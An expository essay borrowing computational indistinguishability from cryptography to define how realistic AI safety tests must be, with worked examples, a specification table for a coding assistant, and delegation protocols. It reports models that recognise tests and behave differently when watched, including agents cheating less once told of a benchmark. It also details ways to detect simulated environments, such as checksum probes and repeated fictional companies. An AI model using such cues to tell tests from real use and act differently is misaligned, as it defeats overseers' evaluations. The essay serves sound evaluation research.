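# Computational indistinguishability as a target for making AI tests match real use

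## What it means for a test to be indistinguishable from real use

Before a company releases an AI model, testers give it a set of inputs (questions, conversations, sometimes a whole simulated office with files and tools), record what it does, and infer how it will behave with customers. That inference holds only if the test inputs represent those of real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this requirement distributional validity and lists it among the minimum conditions for a safety evaluation. Opinion polls and drug trials have the same requirement, but a language model can often recognise a test and may then behave differently, so a clean test result may not carry over to deployment.

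Evaluation awareness is the usual name for a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, treat it strictly as a capability, separate from the propensity to consider, without being prompted, whether a situation is a test and to act on the answer. A model could have the capability and never use it, though at least one current model does seem to use it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the AI company Anthropic ran automated behavioural audits of its Claude Mythos 5.2 and inspected the model's internal activity. A judge model scored 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice.

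How much recognition changes behaviour is less clear. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced reasoning about evaluation, it took fewer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something cruder on another Anthropic model. One added line, announcing that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. (This was a couple of days' work on a single trap environment, and the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly reacted to the line.)

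In contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that simply telling an agent about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. All six of their models also did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations, whereas the usual worry is that models do better in tests.

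If Hsu and Arnesen are right that something in the test inputs led the models to misunderstand what the task required, then stopping the models from thinking "this is a test" would not have closed the gap they found. An input with such a cue differs from a real one whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. This is a reason to define the goal in terms of the inputs rather than the model's beliefs.

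Testers could adopt goals other than indistinguishability. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys several remedies, including limiting what a model learns about evaluations in training and suppressing its awareness directly. Another option is what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it classifies the situation as a test. Perfect invariance would make realistic tests unnecessary, except that testers would still need realism to confirm it, because they would have to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use or in something it cannot distinguish from real use.

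We need to specify how realistic a test should be, and to whom. Cryptographers found an exact answer to a similar question in the 1980s, called computational indistinguishability, which is easiest to understand as a guessing game.

### The distinguishing game

The game involves two probability distributions. The test distribution, T, is the distribution of the tester's inputs, and the deployment distribution, D, is the distribution of inputs a model receives in real use. "Input" covers everything the model reads, including the operator's instructions and tool outputs. D always belongs to a particular product and period. For example, in most of the experiments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, D is the distribution of ChatGPT traffic, excluding enterprise customers and conversations with file attachments.

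The game then goes as follows:

1. A referee flips a fair coin and hides the result.
2. On heads the referee draws one input from D, and on tails one input from T.
3. A distinguisher receives the input, but not the coin.
4. The distinguisher outputs "real" or "test", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

A distinguisher is any procedure that receives an input and makes this guess. A keyword filter counts, and so does a human reviewer, a trained classifier or the tested model itself. It may know a great deal about T and D in advance, since the coin is the only thing the referee keeps back. (This is the cautious convention in cryptography, and it suits language models, which may have read published tests during training.)

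Blind guessing wins half the time, so the score that matters is how far a distinguisher gets beyond that. Let *r* be the probability that it outputs "real" on a real input, and *f* the probability that it outputs "real" on a test input. Its advantage is *r* − *f*. Because the coin is fair, the probability of a correct guess is

½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *f*) = ½ + ½ × (*r* − *f*),

or one half plus half the advantage. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and a distinguisher with an advantage of 1 never errs. If the advantage comes out negative, the distinguisher can simply swap its two answers, which is why cryptographers usually take the absolute value.

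Suppose that 30% of real prompts contain a typo, but only 5% of test prompts do. The rule "a typo means real" then has *r* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, for an advantage of 0.25. Given the fair coin, it guesses correctly 62.5% of the time. The rule misses 70% of the real prompts, but when it outputs "real", it is right six times out of seven. A modest overall advantage is therefore compatible with near-certainty on some inputs.

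Because *f* is subtracted, a figure like the 43% for Mythos 5.2 does not establish any advantage on its own. If the same model also treated 43% of real conversations as tests, *r* and *f* would both be 0.57 and the advantage of its suspicion would be zero. When a model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, its tests still show how it behaves in real use. A tester therefore needs the rate for both tests and real conversations. Williams and colleagues measured both and found that conversations rebuilt from real traffic aroused suspicion about as often as production conversations did, while traditional tests aroused far more.

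### Unlimited and limited computing power

The typo rule looks at one feature of a prompt. The best possible rule would output "real" on exactly those inputs that are more probable under D than under T. Its advantage is the statistical distance between the two distributions, also called total variation distance, which equals half the sum of |D(*x*) − T(*x*)| over every possible input *x*. No procedure can do better, whatever its computing power. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) applies the same bound to the related problem of telling a clean deployment of a model from a tampered one, where it limits both keyword rules and AI judges. If real and test prompts differed only in their typos, the statistical distance would be 0.25 and the typo rule would be optimal. Any further differences could raise the distance but not lower it.

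These results are for a single draw. A distinguisher that receives ten independent prompts from the same source can do much better. For example, the rule "two or more typos mean real" has an advantage of about 0.76. The proof in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* also limits this growth, because the statistical distance for *N* independent draws is at most *N* times the distance for one. That limit is useless after four draws if the distance is 0.25, but if the distance is 0.001, a distinguisher that sees a hundred draws has an advantage of at most 0.1.

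Statistical distance is a strict standard for a tester because it includes differences that nobody could ever find. Suppose a tester fills a fake company database with 1,000-bit access tokens. Hardware noise produced the tokens in the real database, but a pseudorandom generator (an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string) made each fake token from a secret 128-bit seed. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tokens. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could check every seed for a match and be right virtually every time, so the statistical distance is almost 1. Yet if the generator is sound, no procedure that anyone could run does noticeably better than guessing, so the fake tokens serve the tester's purposes as well as real ones would.

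Computational indistinguishability is the standard that lets those tokens pass. The textbook definition concerns two families of distributions, X*ₙ* and Y*ₙ*, where *n* is a security parameter such as the length of a key. The families are computationally indistinguishable if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A and every polynomial *p*,

|Pr(A(X*ₙ*) = 1) − Pr(A(Y*ₙ*) = 1)| < 1/*p*(*n*)

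for all sufficiently large *n*. The left-hand side is the advantage again, with the output 1 in place of "real". "Probabilistic polynomial-time" means that the algorithm may flip coins and that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It is the theorist's stand-in for "feasible". An advantage that eventually drops below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and every other inverse polynomial is negligible. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/*n*³ is not.

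The idea came from a problem with encryption. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out that a cipher can be hard to break and still leak partial information about a message. If two people play cards over the telephone, for example, leaking only a card's suit would ruin the game. Their definition of security therefore uses two opponents with limited computing power. One looks for a pair of messages, and the other, a "line-tapper", receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1. The cipher is secure if the first opponent cannot find a pair for which the line-tapper's probability of outputting 1 differs between the two messages' encryptions by more than an inverse polynomial. If the encryption key is public, a cipher that always encrypts a message the same way is not secure, because the line-tapper can encrypt both messages and check which result matches.

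Goldwasser and Micali then proved that security in this sense gives users of a cipher what they want, which is that an eavesdropper can feasibly compute nothing about a message from its encryption that they couldn't have computed without it. They described the result as a bounded version of Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy, which has to hold against unlimited computing power.

In *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, Yao (1982) developed a general theory of the information that feasible computation can extract, and used it as a framework for both cryptography and pseudorandom numbers. Pseudorandom numbers are defined as numbers that no feasible computation can tell apart from truly random ones. Any efficient program that works with truly random numbers will therefore work essentially as well with pseudorandom ones. If it did not, running the program and checking whether it had worked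 would be a feasible way to tell them apart.

### What the borrowed idea changes

That last argument makes the definition attractive for AI testing. If we replace the program with the model, random numbers with real inputs, and pseudorandom numbers with test inputs, the conclusion is that the model behaves essentially the same way on test inputs as on real ones.

Part of the cryptographic definition does not apply to AI tests, because prompts have no security parameter, such as key length, that a tester could increase to shrink a distinguisher's advantage. The condition "for all sufficiently large *n*" therefore has no meaning for T and D. A concrete version of the definition instead uses two stated numbers, a computing budget and a small maximum advantage. T and D are computationally indistinguishable if no distinguisher within that budget exceeds that advantage. Someone has to choose both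 numbers and justify them.

A test is then realistic only relative to a named class of distinguishers, and one distinguisher may recognize a test that another can't tell from real use. Li and colleagues saw this when several frontier models judged the same transcripts. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, GPT-5.4 more often focused on the underlying task despite the evaluation framing, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 more often treated the explicit signs of evaluation as decisive. The wording of the question also mattered, and prompts that helped one model recognize tests well could leave another near chance.

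Refuting a claim of indistinguishability is also easier than supporting one. One distinguisher with an advantage of 0.25 refutes the claim that no distinguisher in the class exceeds 0.05. A distinguisher that fails is only weak evidence for the claim, because the claim covers every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has tried. In the toy example, a tester could add typos to test prompts until 30% of them have one, which would reduce the typo rule's advantage to zero. Rules based on other features may work as well as before, and a rule based on *which* words contain the typos may now work better.

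For AI tests, the class has to include the model under test, with at least the reasoning time and tools it will have in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalises the dangerous case as a condition inside the model that holds for at most a small share ε of test inputs and at least a larger share δ of deployment inputs. If the model behaves badly only when the condition holds, a tester will rarely see the bad behaviour. But a procedure that runs the model and checks whether the condition holds is a distinguisher with an advantage of at least δ − ε. So if T and D are indistinguishable to a class that contains this procedure, with a tolerance below δ − ε, the model cannot have such a condition. This is true even if the model never mentions tests and has no concept of one. Human reviewers who find the test convincing cannot substitute for the model, since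 the condition may depend on something that no human would notice.

Including the model makes the target hard to meet, and perhaps impossible for some tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion that comes from the environment (the files, the tools, the setting) from suspicion that comes from the task. A better-built environment can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in deployment. If a model has this information, the task itself is evidence of a test, however realistic the fake files are, and a tester could match today's D only by giving up the task.

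## Setting up the game: what is compared, and who tries to tell it apart

A tester can check whether T and D are indistinguishable only after specifying what counts as one draw, which distinguishers are allowed, how much computation they can use and how many draws they see. A test can pass under one set of choices and fail badly under another, so two testers who both report success may have shown quite different things.

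### One prompt, a transcript or a live environment

The smallest thing to compare is a single prompt, which is easy to do and may be enough for a chatbot that answers one-off questions. But an agent reads much more than the user's opening message. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and every tool result is another place where a simulation can differ from real use.

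In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor, a model that invents a test scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. They gave the auditor the first user message from each of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had it recreate the rest. An instance of the model under test then saw each re-creation next to the original and picked the more realistic one. A distinguisher that saw only the opening messages could hardly have told the tests from real use, because the tests borrowed those messages from real sessions. But when the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8, compared transcripts, even the better of the researchers' two techniques for making audits realistic won fewer than 20% of the comparisons (50% would be parity). The transcripts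 were also short, ending before the second user message.

Differences too small to notice in a single tool result can add up over a session. Suppose each simulated tool result, given everything before it, is at a statistical distance of 0.005 from a real one. Over 200 results these distances sum to 1, the maximum possible statistical distance, so they no longer limit how easily a whole simulated session can be told apart from a real one.

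A transcript contains only what the model happened to do, so it can miss flaws that other actions would expose. For example, a language model might simulate a terminal by writing plausible output. Sessions in which an agent reads and edits a few files might look perfect. But an agent could also ask the terminal for a file's SHA-256 checksum, a 64-character fingerprint that depends on every byte of the file, and then compute the checksum itself. The simulator's made-up answer will almost certainly be wrong. If hardly anyone runs that check in ordinary sessions, the transcripts will pass as real even though an agent using the terminal could detect the simulation. Williams and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they simulated tools for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Showing the simulator the original session made it more realistic, but they note that this helps less when the new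 model takes a substantially different path from the old one. An agent that is probing its surroundings will often take a different path.

A larger unit makes the test stricter, because a distinguisher with the whole transcript can ignore everything except the prompt, and one that can operate the environment can repeat whatever the agent in the transcript did. So a pass in the live environment implies a pass on transcripts and prompts, but not the other way round. Smaller units take fewer resources to test, and the tester can learn what to repair from a failure on one tool result. For the final claim, the sensible unit is whatever the model will work with in deployment, which for an agent with a terminal is the live environment.

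The tester also has to decide what to hold fixed. A transcript contains the assistant's own replies, and a distinguisher can use those to tell real sessions from test sessions. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge compared them with test sessions it had produced itself. A judge could in principle have told them apart by writing style alone, without using any differences in the environment.

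In one comparison, the institute's researchers also held the task fixed by summarising real coding sessions and having their auditor stage the same tasks again. Most of the judge models then did worse than chance at picking out the tests, and the best reached 62%. The researchers describe this result as near chance, but 62% is about what the typo rule from the previous section scores, and that rule has an advantage of 0.25. When sabotage scenarios replaced the ordinary tasks, every judge tended to rate the tests as more test-like than real use.

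### Who may try

The simplest way to use the model under test as a distinguisher is to ask it, as both Ahlqvist and colleagues and the British institute did. The answer depends heavily on the model. In a version of the experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, unimproved audits won 66% of comparisons when Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7.

The 66% win rate means the tests can still be told apart from real transcripts. If Haiku picks the test as the real transcript two times out of three, reversing its answers gives a distinguisher that is right two times out of three. Indistinguishability requires a win rate close to 50%, so a tester who only maximises the win rate can overshoot.

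When researchers ask the model, the wording of the question matters, so the institute's researchers rotated through eight prompts. The model might also do less than its best. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the audited model as both critic and selector of the auditor's moves. They acknowledge that this gives the model influence over its own audit and could allow collusion, though they saw no sign of it.

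Fine-tuning the same model on labelled examples of T and D reduces both problems, because the training rewards it for using any difference it can represent. But the training also supplies knowledge the deployed model may lack, since that model isn't given a few thousand sessions labelled "real" and "test". When a fine-tuned copy succeeds, the tester learns that a difference exists and that a model of this kind can find it, but not that the original model would notice it. Fine-tuning may therefore set a stricter standard than the tester needs. That standard is still useful because the original model's training data may include published test transcripts.

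A stronger model belongs in the class if the tester plans to reuse the tests. The institute's near-chance result came from models of late 2025. In a similar comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues, newer models picked the real session more than 80% of the time. The two groups used different sessions and software, so better models may not fully explain the difference. People with tools are slow and expensive, but they may think of a check, like the checksum, that nobody prompted a model to try.

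It also matters what a distinguisher knows about how the tester makes the tests. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, worked out a useful template for a different problem, namely how to judge a program that predicts individual probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Their definition names its distinguishers explicitly. For a class 𝒜 and a tolerance ε, the predictor passes if no member of 𝒜 has an advantage above ε in telling real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the program's probabilities. They then imagine a medical board as the distinguisher and give it four levels of access. The levels carry over if we put the test generator (the auditor, its instructions and its simulated tools) in the place of the program:

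| Access | Medical board | Distinguisher of AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient files with real or simulated outcomes | The session alone |
| Sample | Also the program's prediction for each of those patients | Also the probability that the generator would produce that session |
| Oracle | May run the program on any patient | May run the generator on any scenario |
| Code | May read the program's code | May read the generator's code and instructions |

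It is much harder to build a predictor that passes when the distinguishers have more access to it. For distinguishers of size *s*, Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor of size about *s*/ε² is enough at the first two levels. If the distinguishers can make *q* queries to the predictor, the construction grows to *s* × *q* raised to a power of order 1/ε². Under an assumption about how hard it is to count cliques in graphs, they also prove that no general construction can keep the size to a fixed polynomial in *s* and 1/ε. These bounds are for yes-or-no outcomes and don't transfer to transcripts, but they are a reason not to assume that a generator that passes at one level will pass at the next.

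Testers may give a model more access than they realise. Ahlqvist and colleagues released both of their techniques as open source, so a later model trained on public code could have something close to code access. A tester who claims indistinguishability only at the "none" level has to keep the generator out of the training data as well as the session.

### A budget in place of a security parameter

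Prompts have no security parameter, so a claim about tests has to state a computing budget and a maximum advantage. For one fixed pair of distributions, a limit of "polynomial time" excludes nothing, because a program could contain a table of every input that is more probable under D than under T. The table would be enormous, but its size would be constant.

*Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) states most of its results in this concrete form. Its distinguishers are circuits (fixed networks of logic gates), and the budget is the number of gates. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition for queries that one party sends to another's model, but it measures advantage as the probability of a correct answer minus one half. A distinguisher that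 is right 62.5% of the time has an advantage of 0.25 in the first paper and 0.125 in the second, so published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

Gate counts are not a useful budget for a language model. A practical budget would limit reasoning tokens per decision, tool calls, labelled examples and the effort put into finding a good distinguisher. When Williams and colleagues tested their simulated Codex sessions, for example, agents alternately improved the simulator's and discriminator's prompts over eight iterations. A discriminator improved this way provides a stronger test than a first prompt, so a claim of indistinguishability should state the number of iterations.

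A distinguisher with a limited budget may fail to tell T and D apart even when they are statistically far apart, as with the fake access tokens in the previous section. In *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich (1990) showed that two efficiently sampleable families of distributions can be statistically far apart yet computationally indistinguishable if and only if pseudorandom generators exist.

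The token example gives one direction. The argument for the other starts with two such families and attaches to each draw a label that records which family it came from. No feasible procedure can tell these correct labels from coin flips, because a procedure that could would also be able to tell the families apart. But when enough draws are bundled together, their content almost determines the label, so the correctly labelled data are less random than they look. Data with this property can be turned into a pseudorandom generator.

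This is discouraging for test inputs. If a tester's T were far from D but no feasible distinguisher could tell them apart, the tester would in effect have what is needed to build a cryptographic system. Cryptographers achieve this deliberately, starting from a problem they have reason to think is hard. An auditor that writes fake emails from a project manager isn't relying on a hard problem, so nothing prevents a model from noticing if the emails are a little too polite.

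Głuch and colleagues prove that queries close to a tester's ideal exist. These queries make any model trained within given resources err, and a defender with those resources cannot tell them from ordinary data. However, building an example required fully homomorphic encryption (a way of computing on encrypted data), and they prove that any learning task with this property yields a cryptographic primitive. For ordinary test inputs, the tester's claim that they can't be told apart from real use rests on the failure of the distinguishers tried so far.

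### One input or many

So far the distinguisher has seen one input, but a deployed model may see several. An assistant with memory carries notes between sessions, and a model's training data may include last year's tests. Let *k* be the number of independent inputs, all from T or all from D, that the distinguisher sees before it answers.

The hybrid argument limits how much extra inputs can help a distinguisher. When *k* = 3, the sources TTT, DTT, DDT and DDD form a sequence in which neighbours differ in one position. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "real" on TTT and on DDD. That difference is the sum of the three changes between neighbours, so at least one change is at least a third of the total. We can build a distinguisher for one input by putting the input in the position where those two neighbours differ, filling the other two with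 fresh draws from D and T as required, and running the original procedure. It has at least a third of the original advantage. So if no distinguisher with one input has an advantage above δ, none with *k* inputs has an advantage above *k*δ.

The advantage may grow much more slowly than the bound *k*δ. Marcussen and colleagues give the example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. The bound would allow this with about 1/ε flips, but it takes about 1/ε². With ε = 0.01 and 100 flips, the best advantage is only about 0.08. The advantage grows faster when an internal web address appears in 1% of real sessions and never in tests. The statistical distance for one draw is again 0.01, but the rule "the address appears at least once in 100 sessions" has an advantage of 0.63. A tester should therefore worry more about a rare giveaway than about a slight shift in something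 common.

The argument also requires the new distinguisher to fill the empty positions. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, name two standard cases in which it can: efficient algorithms can sample both distributions, or the distinguishers are circuits, which may have suitable samples built in. For ordinary algorithms and distributions that they can't sample, the argument fails, and its conclusion can be false.

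Goldreich and Meyer (1996), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, give a simple counterexample. Choose any *t* algorithms, and for each *n*-bit string list the *t* probabilities with which they output 1. The average of these lists over all strings describes how the algorithms behave on uniformly random input. By a standard geometric fact, a weighted average of at most *t* + 1 of the lists gives the same result. So if we sample only from those strings, with those weights, all *t* algorithms have zero advantage in distinguishing the samples from uniformly random ones. By letting *t* grow slowly with *n*, Goldreich and Meyer extend this to every efficient algorithm that receives one sample. An algorithm that receives two samples can check whether they are identical. This works because two samples from the small set match with probability at least 1/(*t* + 1), while two uniformly random strings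 almost never match.

Goldreich and Sudan then constructed, for every *k* up to a polynomial in *n*, a distribution that efficient algorithms cannot tell from uniform with *k* samples but can with *k* + 1. Each sample is a point on a secret polynomial curve of degree *k* over a finite field. With *k* points the samples look random, but *k* + 1 points determine the curve, and an algorithm can then check a property of the curve that the designer fixed in advance. When *k* = 1, for example, the curve is a line, so two points are enough to determine it.

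These constructions are artificial, but Goldreich and Meyer's has a counterpart in testing. A tester might polish a dozen scenarios until each one could pass for real on its own, but a model that sees the same fictional company in two of them can tell that they are tests. Testers often lack the guarantee, because many of them, especially outside evaluators, can rarely draw from D at will. Without such draws, a good result on single inputs does not imply a good result on two.

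A tester with a stock of real sessions can either imitate the circuits, by giving the single-input distinguisher *k* − 1 labelled sessions from each side as reference material, or measure the advantage directly on groups of *k* sessions.

Side-by-side judging, as in the re-creation experiment, is a slightly different game. A judge can apply any single-input rule with advantage *a* to both transcripts and guess when the answers match, which makes it right with probability ½ + *a*/2. The best judge does at least that well and may do better. *Distinguishing Two Probability Ensembles with One Sample from each Ensemble* (Antunes, Buhrman and colleagues, 2015) constructs distributions that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from any fixed number of samples of one of them, although one sample of each is enough to reveal that the pair is mixed. (As before, the difference disappears for circuits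 and when both distributions are easy to sample.) A deployed model does not normally get a real session and a fake one to compare, so parity against the best possible side-by-side judge is, if anything, more than the tester needs.

### A specification for a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new coding assistant will misreport its own work, for example by saying it ran tests when it did not. This case is convenient because the behaviour can occur in everyday tasks, so the tester does not have to stage an unusual one. The numbers below are illustrative.

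| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| D | Sessions of the company's engineers with the current assistant over the past 30 days, drawn uniformly |
| T | Sessions that an auditor stages from summaries of other real tasks, in the same agent software |
| Unit | A whole session of up to 100 tool calls, including the operator's instructions and tool definitions |
| Held fixed | The current assistant writes the replies on both sides |
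| Probing | The current assistant may run 20 extra commands of its choice in each environment |
| Distinguishers | The new model, prompted; the new model, fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled sessions from each side; the strongest model available, with the generator's code |
| Budget | 50,000 reasoning tokens per decision, a code interpreter, and one week of automated search for better prompts |
| Number of inputs | Five sessions from the same source, because the assistant's memory covers five |
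| Maximum advantage | 0.05 for the five sessions together |

Having the current assistant do the probing is a compromise. Ideally the new model would do it, but Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it first. The current assistant is already in service and can probe safely, but it might miss commands that the new model would think of.

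The last two lines affect how many sessions the tester needs. If the tester relied on the hybrid argument, the advantage for a single session would have to be at most 0.01. Estimating an advantage to within 0.01 with 95% confidence can take about 19,200 sessions from each side. Estimating the advantage directly on groups of five, to within 0.05, takes only about 770 groups, or 3,850 sessions, from each side. It also doesn't require anyone to be able to sample D on demand.

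Williams and colleagues' Codex experiment would fill in part of this table. They compared real and simulated versions of the final turn of a real session, holding everything before it fixed. Given both versions side by side, a prompted GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% before the simulator had access to the code, past tool results and other aids. For the table's prompted-model row, that is very close to the 50% expected from guessing. We don't yet know how well a fine-tuned distinguisher, or one that could run its own commands, would do.

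## Where indistinguishable tests can be proved: checking an untrusted computer

For a coding assistant, the best available evidence of indistinguishability is a list of distinguishers that have failed. For the simpler problem of checking a computer that may return wrong answers, computer scientists have methods that provably prevent the computer from distinguishing a test from real work. These methods change the real questions as well as the test questions, whereas AI testers usually change only the tests.

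### Giving real questions the distribution of the tests

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied a program P that should compute a function f but may contain errors. Running P on random inputs shows how often it errs, but this is little help to a user who needs the value of f on an input where P is wrong.

Suppose f(*x*) = 5*x* mod 13, the remainder when 5*x* is divided by 13, and P is right on every input except 4, where it returns 0 instead of 7. A random test finds the error with probability 1/13, but if the user asks only about 4, P is always wrong. T is uniform over 0 to 12 and D puts all its probability on 4, so the statistical distance between them is 12/13, close to the maximum of 1.

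The remedy relies on f being linear, which means that f(*x* + *r*) = f(*x*) + f(*r*), with all sums taken mod 13. It follows that f(*x*) = f(*x* + *r*) − f(*r*). To find f(4), the user picks *r* at random from 0 to 12, asks P about 4 + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts:

| *r* | Queries | P's answers | Difference mod 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 and 11 | 10 and 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 and 6 | 11 and 4 | 7 |
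| 4 | 8 and 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The procedure gives a wrong answer only when *r* = 0 or *r* = 4, because only then does the user send 4 to P. The user therefore gets the right answer for 11 of the 13 values of *r*, even though P always fails on this input. The user can also repeat the procedure with fresh values of *r* and take the most common result.

Each query, taken alone, is uniformly distributed. This is obvious for *r*. For 4 + *r*, each value *y* comes from exactly one choice of *r*, namely *y* − 4, so all thirteen values are equally likely. *Lecture 2* (Rubinfeld and Chronis, 2006) gives this argument for any fixed element of any finite group. A single query therefore has the same distribution whether the user wants f(4), wants f(9) or is only testing P. The statistical distance between these cases is now zero, so P could not tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

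That is why test results carry over to real use. If P is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, the chance that it answers either query wrongly is at most 2ε, whatever the user wanted to know. With ε = 1/8, each round gives the right answer with probability at least 3/4, and the chance that the most common answer over 100 rounds is wrong is below four in a million.

The user can also test P without a trusted source of right answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out that a second program, written for comparison, may well contain the same mistake as P. The self-tester instead draws two random inputs and checks that P's answers to them add up to P's answer for their sum. It also checks that P's answer rises by f(1), here 5, when the input rises by 1. Without that second check, a program that always computed 6*x* would pass.

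A function can pass the addition check on most pairs and still be far from linear. Rubinfeld and Chronis describe one, due to Coppersmith, that passes on seven pairs out of nine but agrees with the nearest linear function on only a third of inputs. Any function that fails on a share δ of pairs, with δ below 2/9, agrees with a linear function on all but about δ/2 of its inputs.

The general property is random self-reducibility, which means that f(*x*) is easy to compute from the values of f at a few inputs, each random on its own. Warmbrand lists functions that such a corrector can handle, including integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields. To multiply two numbers, for example, the user splits each at random into two parts and adds the four resulting products.

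The guarantee covers only one query at a time, because the theory treats P as a fixed function whose answer to each query doesn't depend on the others. If a program with memory were told that the user wanted f(4), it could detect two queries that differ by 4, add 1 to its answer for 4 + *r*, and make the user's result wrong every time. It could also recognise the self-tester's checks, since one query is the sum of two others, and answer those correctly. This is an extreme case of the gap between one sample and several, because the advantage is zero on single queries and very large on pairs.

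### Hiding a test from a dishonest server

*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) allows for a server that remembers everything and is trying to cheat. A cloud company might, for instance, return made-up answers to save computing time. The paper's method works for any function F that the server can feasibly compute, not only linear ones.

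It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server turn an encryption of *x* into an encryption of F(*x*) without decrypting anything. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* showed how to build such a scheme. The encryption must also be semantically secure, which amounts to Goldwasser and Micali's condition that no feasible procedure can tell the encryptions of two messages apart.

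In its simplest version the protocol goes as follows:

1. In advance, the client encrypts a dummy input, 0, runs F on the ciphertext and stores the result.
2. When a real input *x* comes up, the client encrypts it too.
3. The client sends both ciphertexts to the server, in an order decided by a coin flip.
4. The server runs F on both and returns two encrypted answers.
5. The client compares the answer to the dummy with the stored one. If they match exactly, the client decrypts the other answer and accepts it. Otherwise the client rejects both.

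To fool the client, the server must answer the dummy correctly and the real query wrongly. How often can it manage that?

Suppose first that both ciphertexts contained 0. They would then differ only in their roles, which depend on a coin the server hasn't seen. Let *a* be the probability that the server answers only the real query wrongly, and *b* the probability that it answers only the dummy wrongly. By symmetry *a* = *b*. The two events can't both happen, so *a* + *b* ≤ 1 and *a* ≤ ½. A server that falsifies exactly one answer goes undetected at most half the time, and the client always catches a server that falsifies both.

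In fact one ciphertext contains *x*, so the proof relies on the encryption's security. If a server could fool the client noticeably more than half the time, anyone could use it to break the encryption. They would take a mystery ciphertext that contains either 0 or *x*, pair it with a fresh encryption of 0, shuffle the two and send them to the server. They would then run F on both to check whether the server had falsified only the result for the mystery one. By the symmetry argument, this would happen at most half the time if the mystery ciphertext contained 0, but noticeably more often if it contained *x*. That difference would distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of *x*, which semantic security rules out. So the server's chance of success is at most ½ plus a negligible amount.

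This distinguisher has to run F, so the security assumption must allow an attacker enough computation to do that. Chung and colleagues therefore advise clients to delegate only computations that take far less work than breaking the encryption would.

A 50% chance of getting caught may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the client can do much better by sending *t* encryptions of *x* and *t* of 0, all shuffled together. The client accepts only if every dummy answer matches its stored value and all *t* real answers decrypt to the same thing. To get a wrong result accepted, the server must falsify the answers to all the real queries and none of the dummies. It has no feasible way to tell which of the C(2*t*, *t*) possible sets of *t* ciphertexts is the real one, so its chance of success is at most 1/C(2*t*, *t*), again plus a negligible amount. That is 1 in 6 for *t* = 2, 1 in 252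 for *t* = 5 and 1 in 184,756 for *t* = 10. If the client instead sent ten separate pairs, each ordered by its own coin flip, the server's chance would be 1 in 1,024.

Each dummy works only once, because a server that saw the same ciphertext again would recognize it as a test. Preparing a new dummy takes the client as much computation as running F on encrypted data, so Chung and colleagues make the dummies reusable by wrapping the whole message in a second layer of encryption with a new key each time. The server then computes without seeing the inner ciphertexts. Even then, the client's verdict can leak information about the dummies, so the client must either keep the verdicts secret or prepare new dummies after a rejection.

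### Why encryption does not hide a test from a language model

In both methods, the client puts real questions and tests through the same disguise, which removes every difference that the computer could use. The client therefore doesn't need to know what D looks like or design tests to resemble real questions. A user who asks about the same number every day gets the same protection as one whose questions vary.

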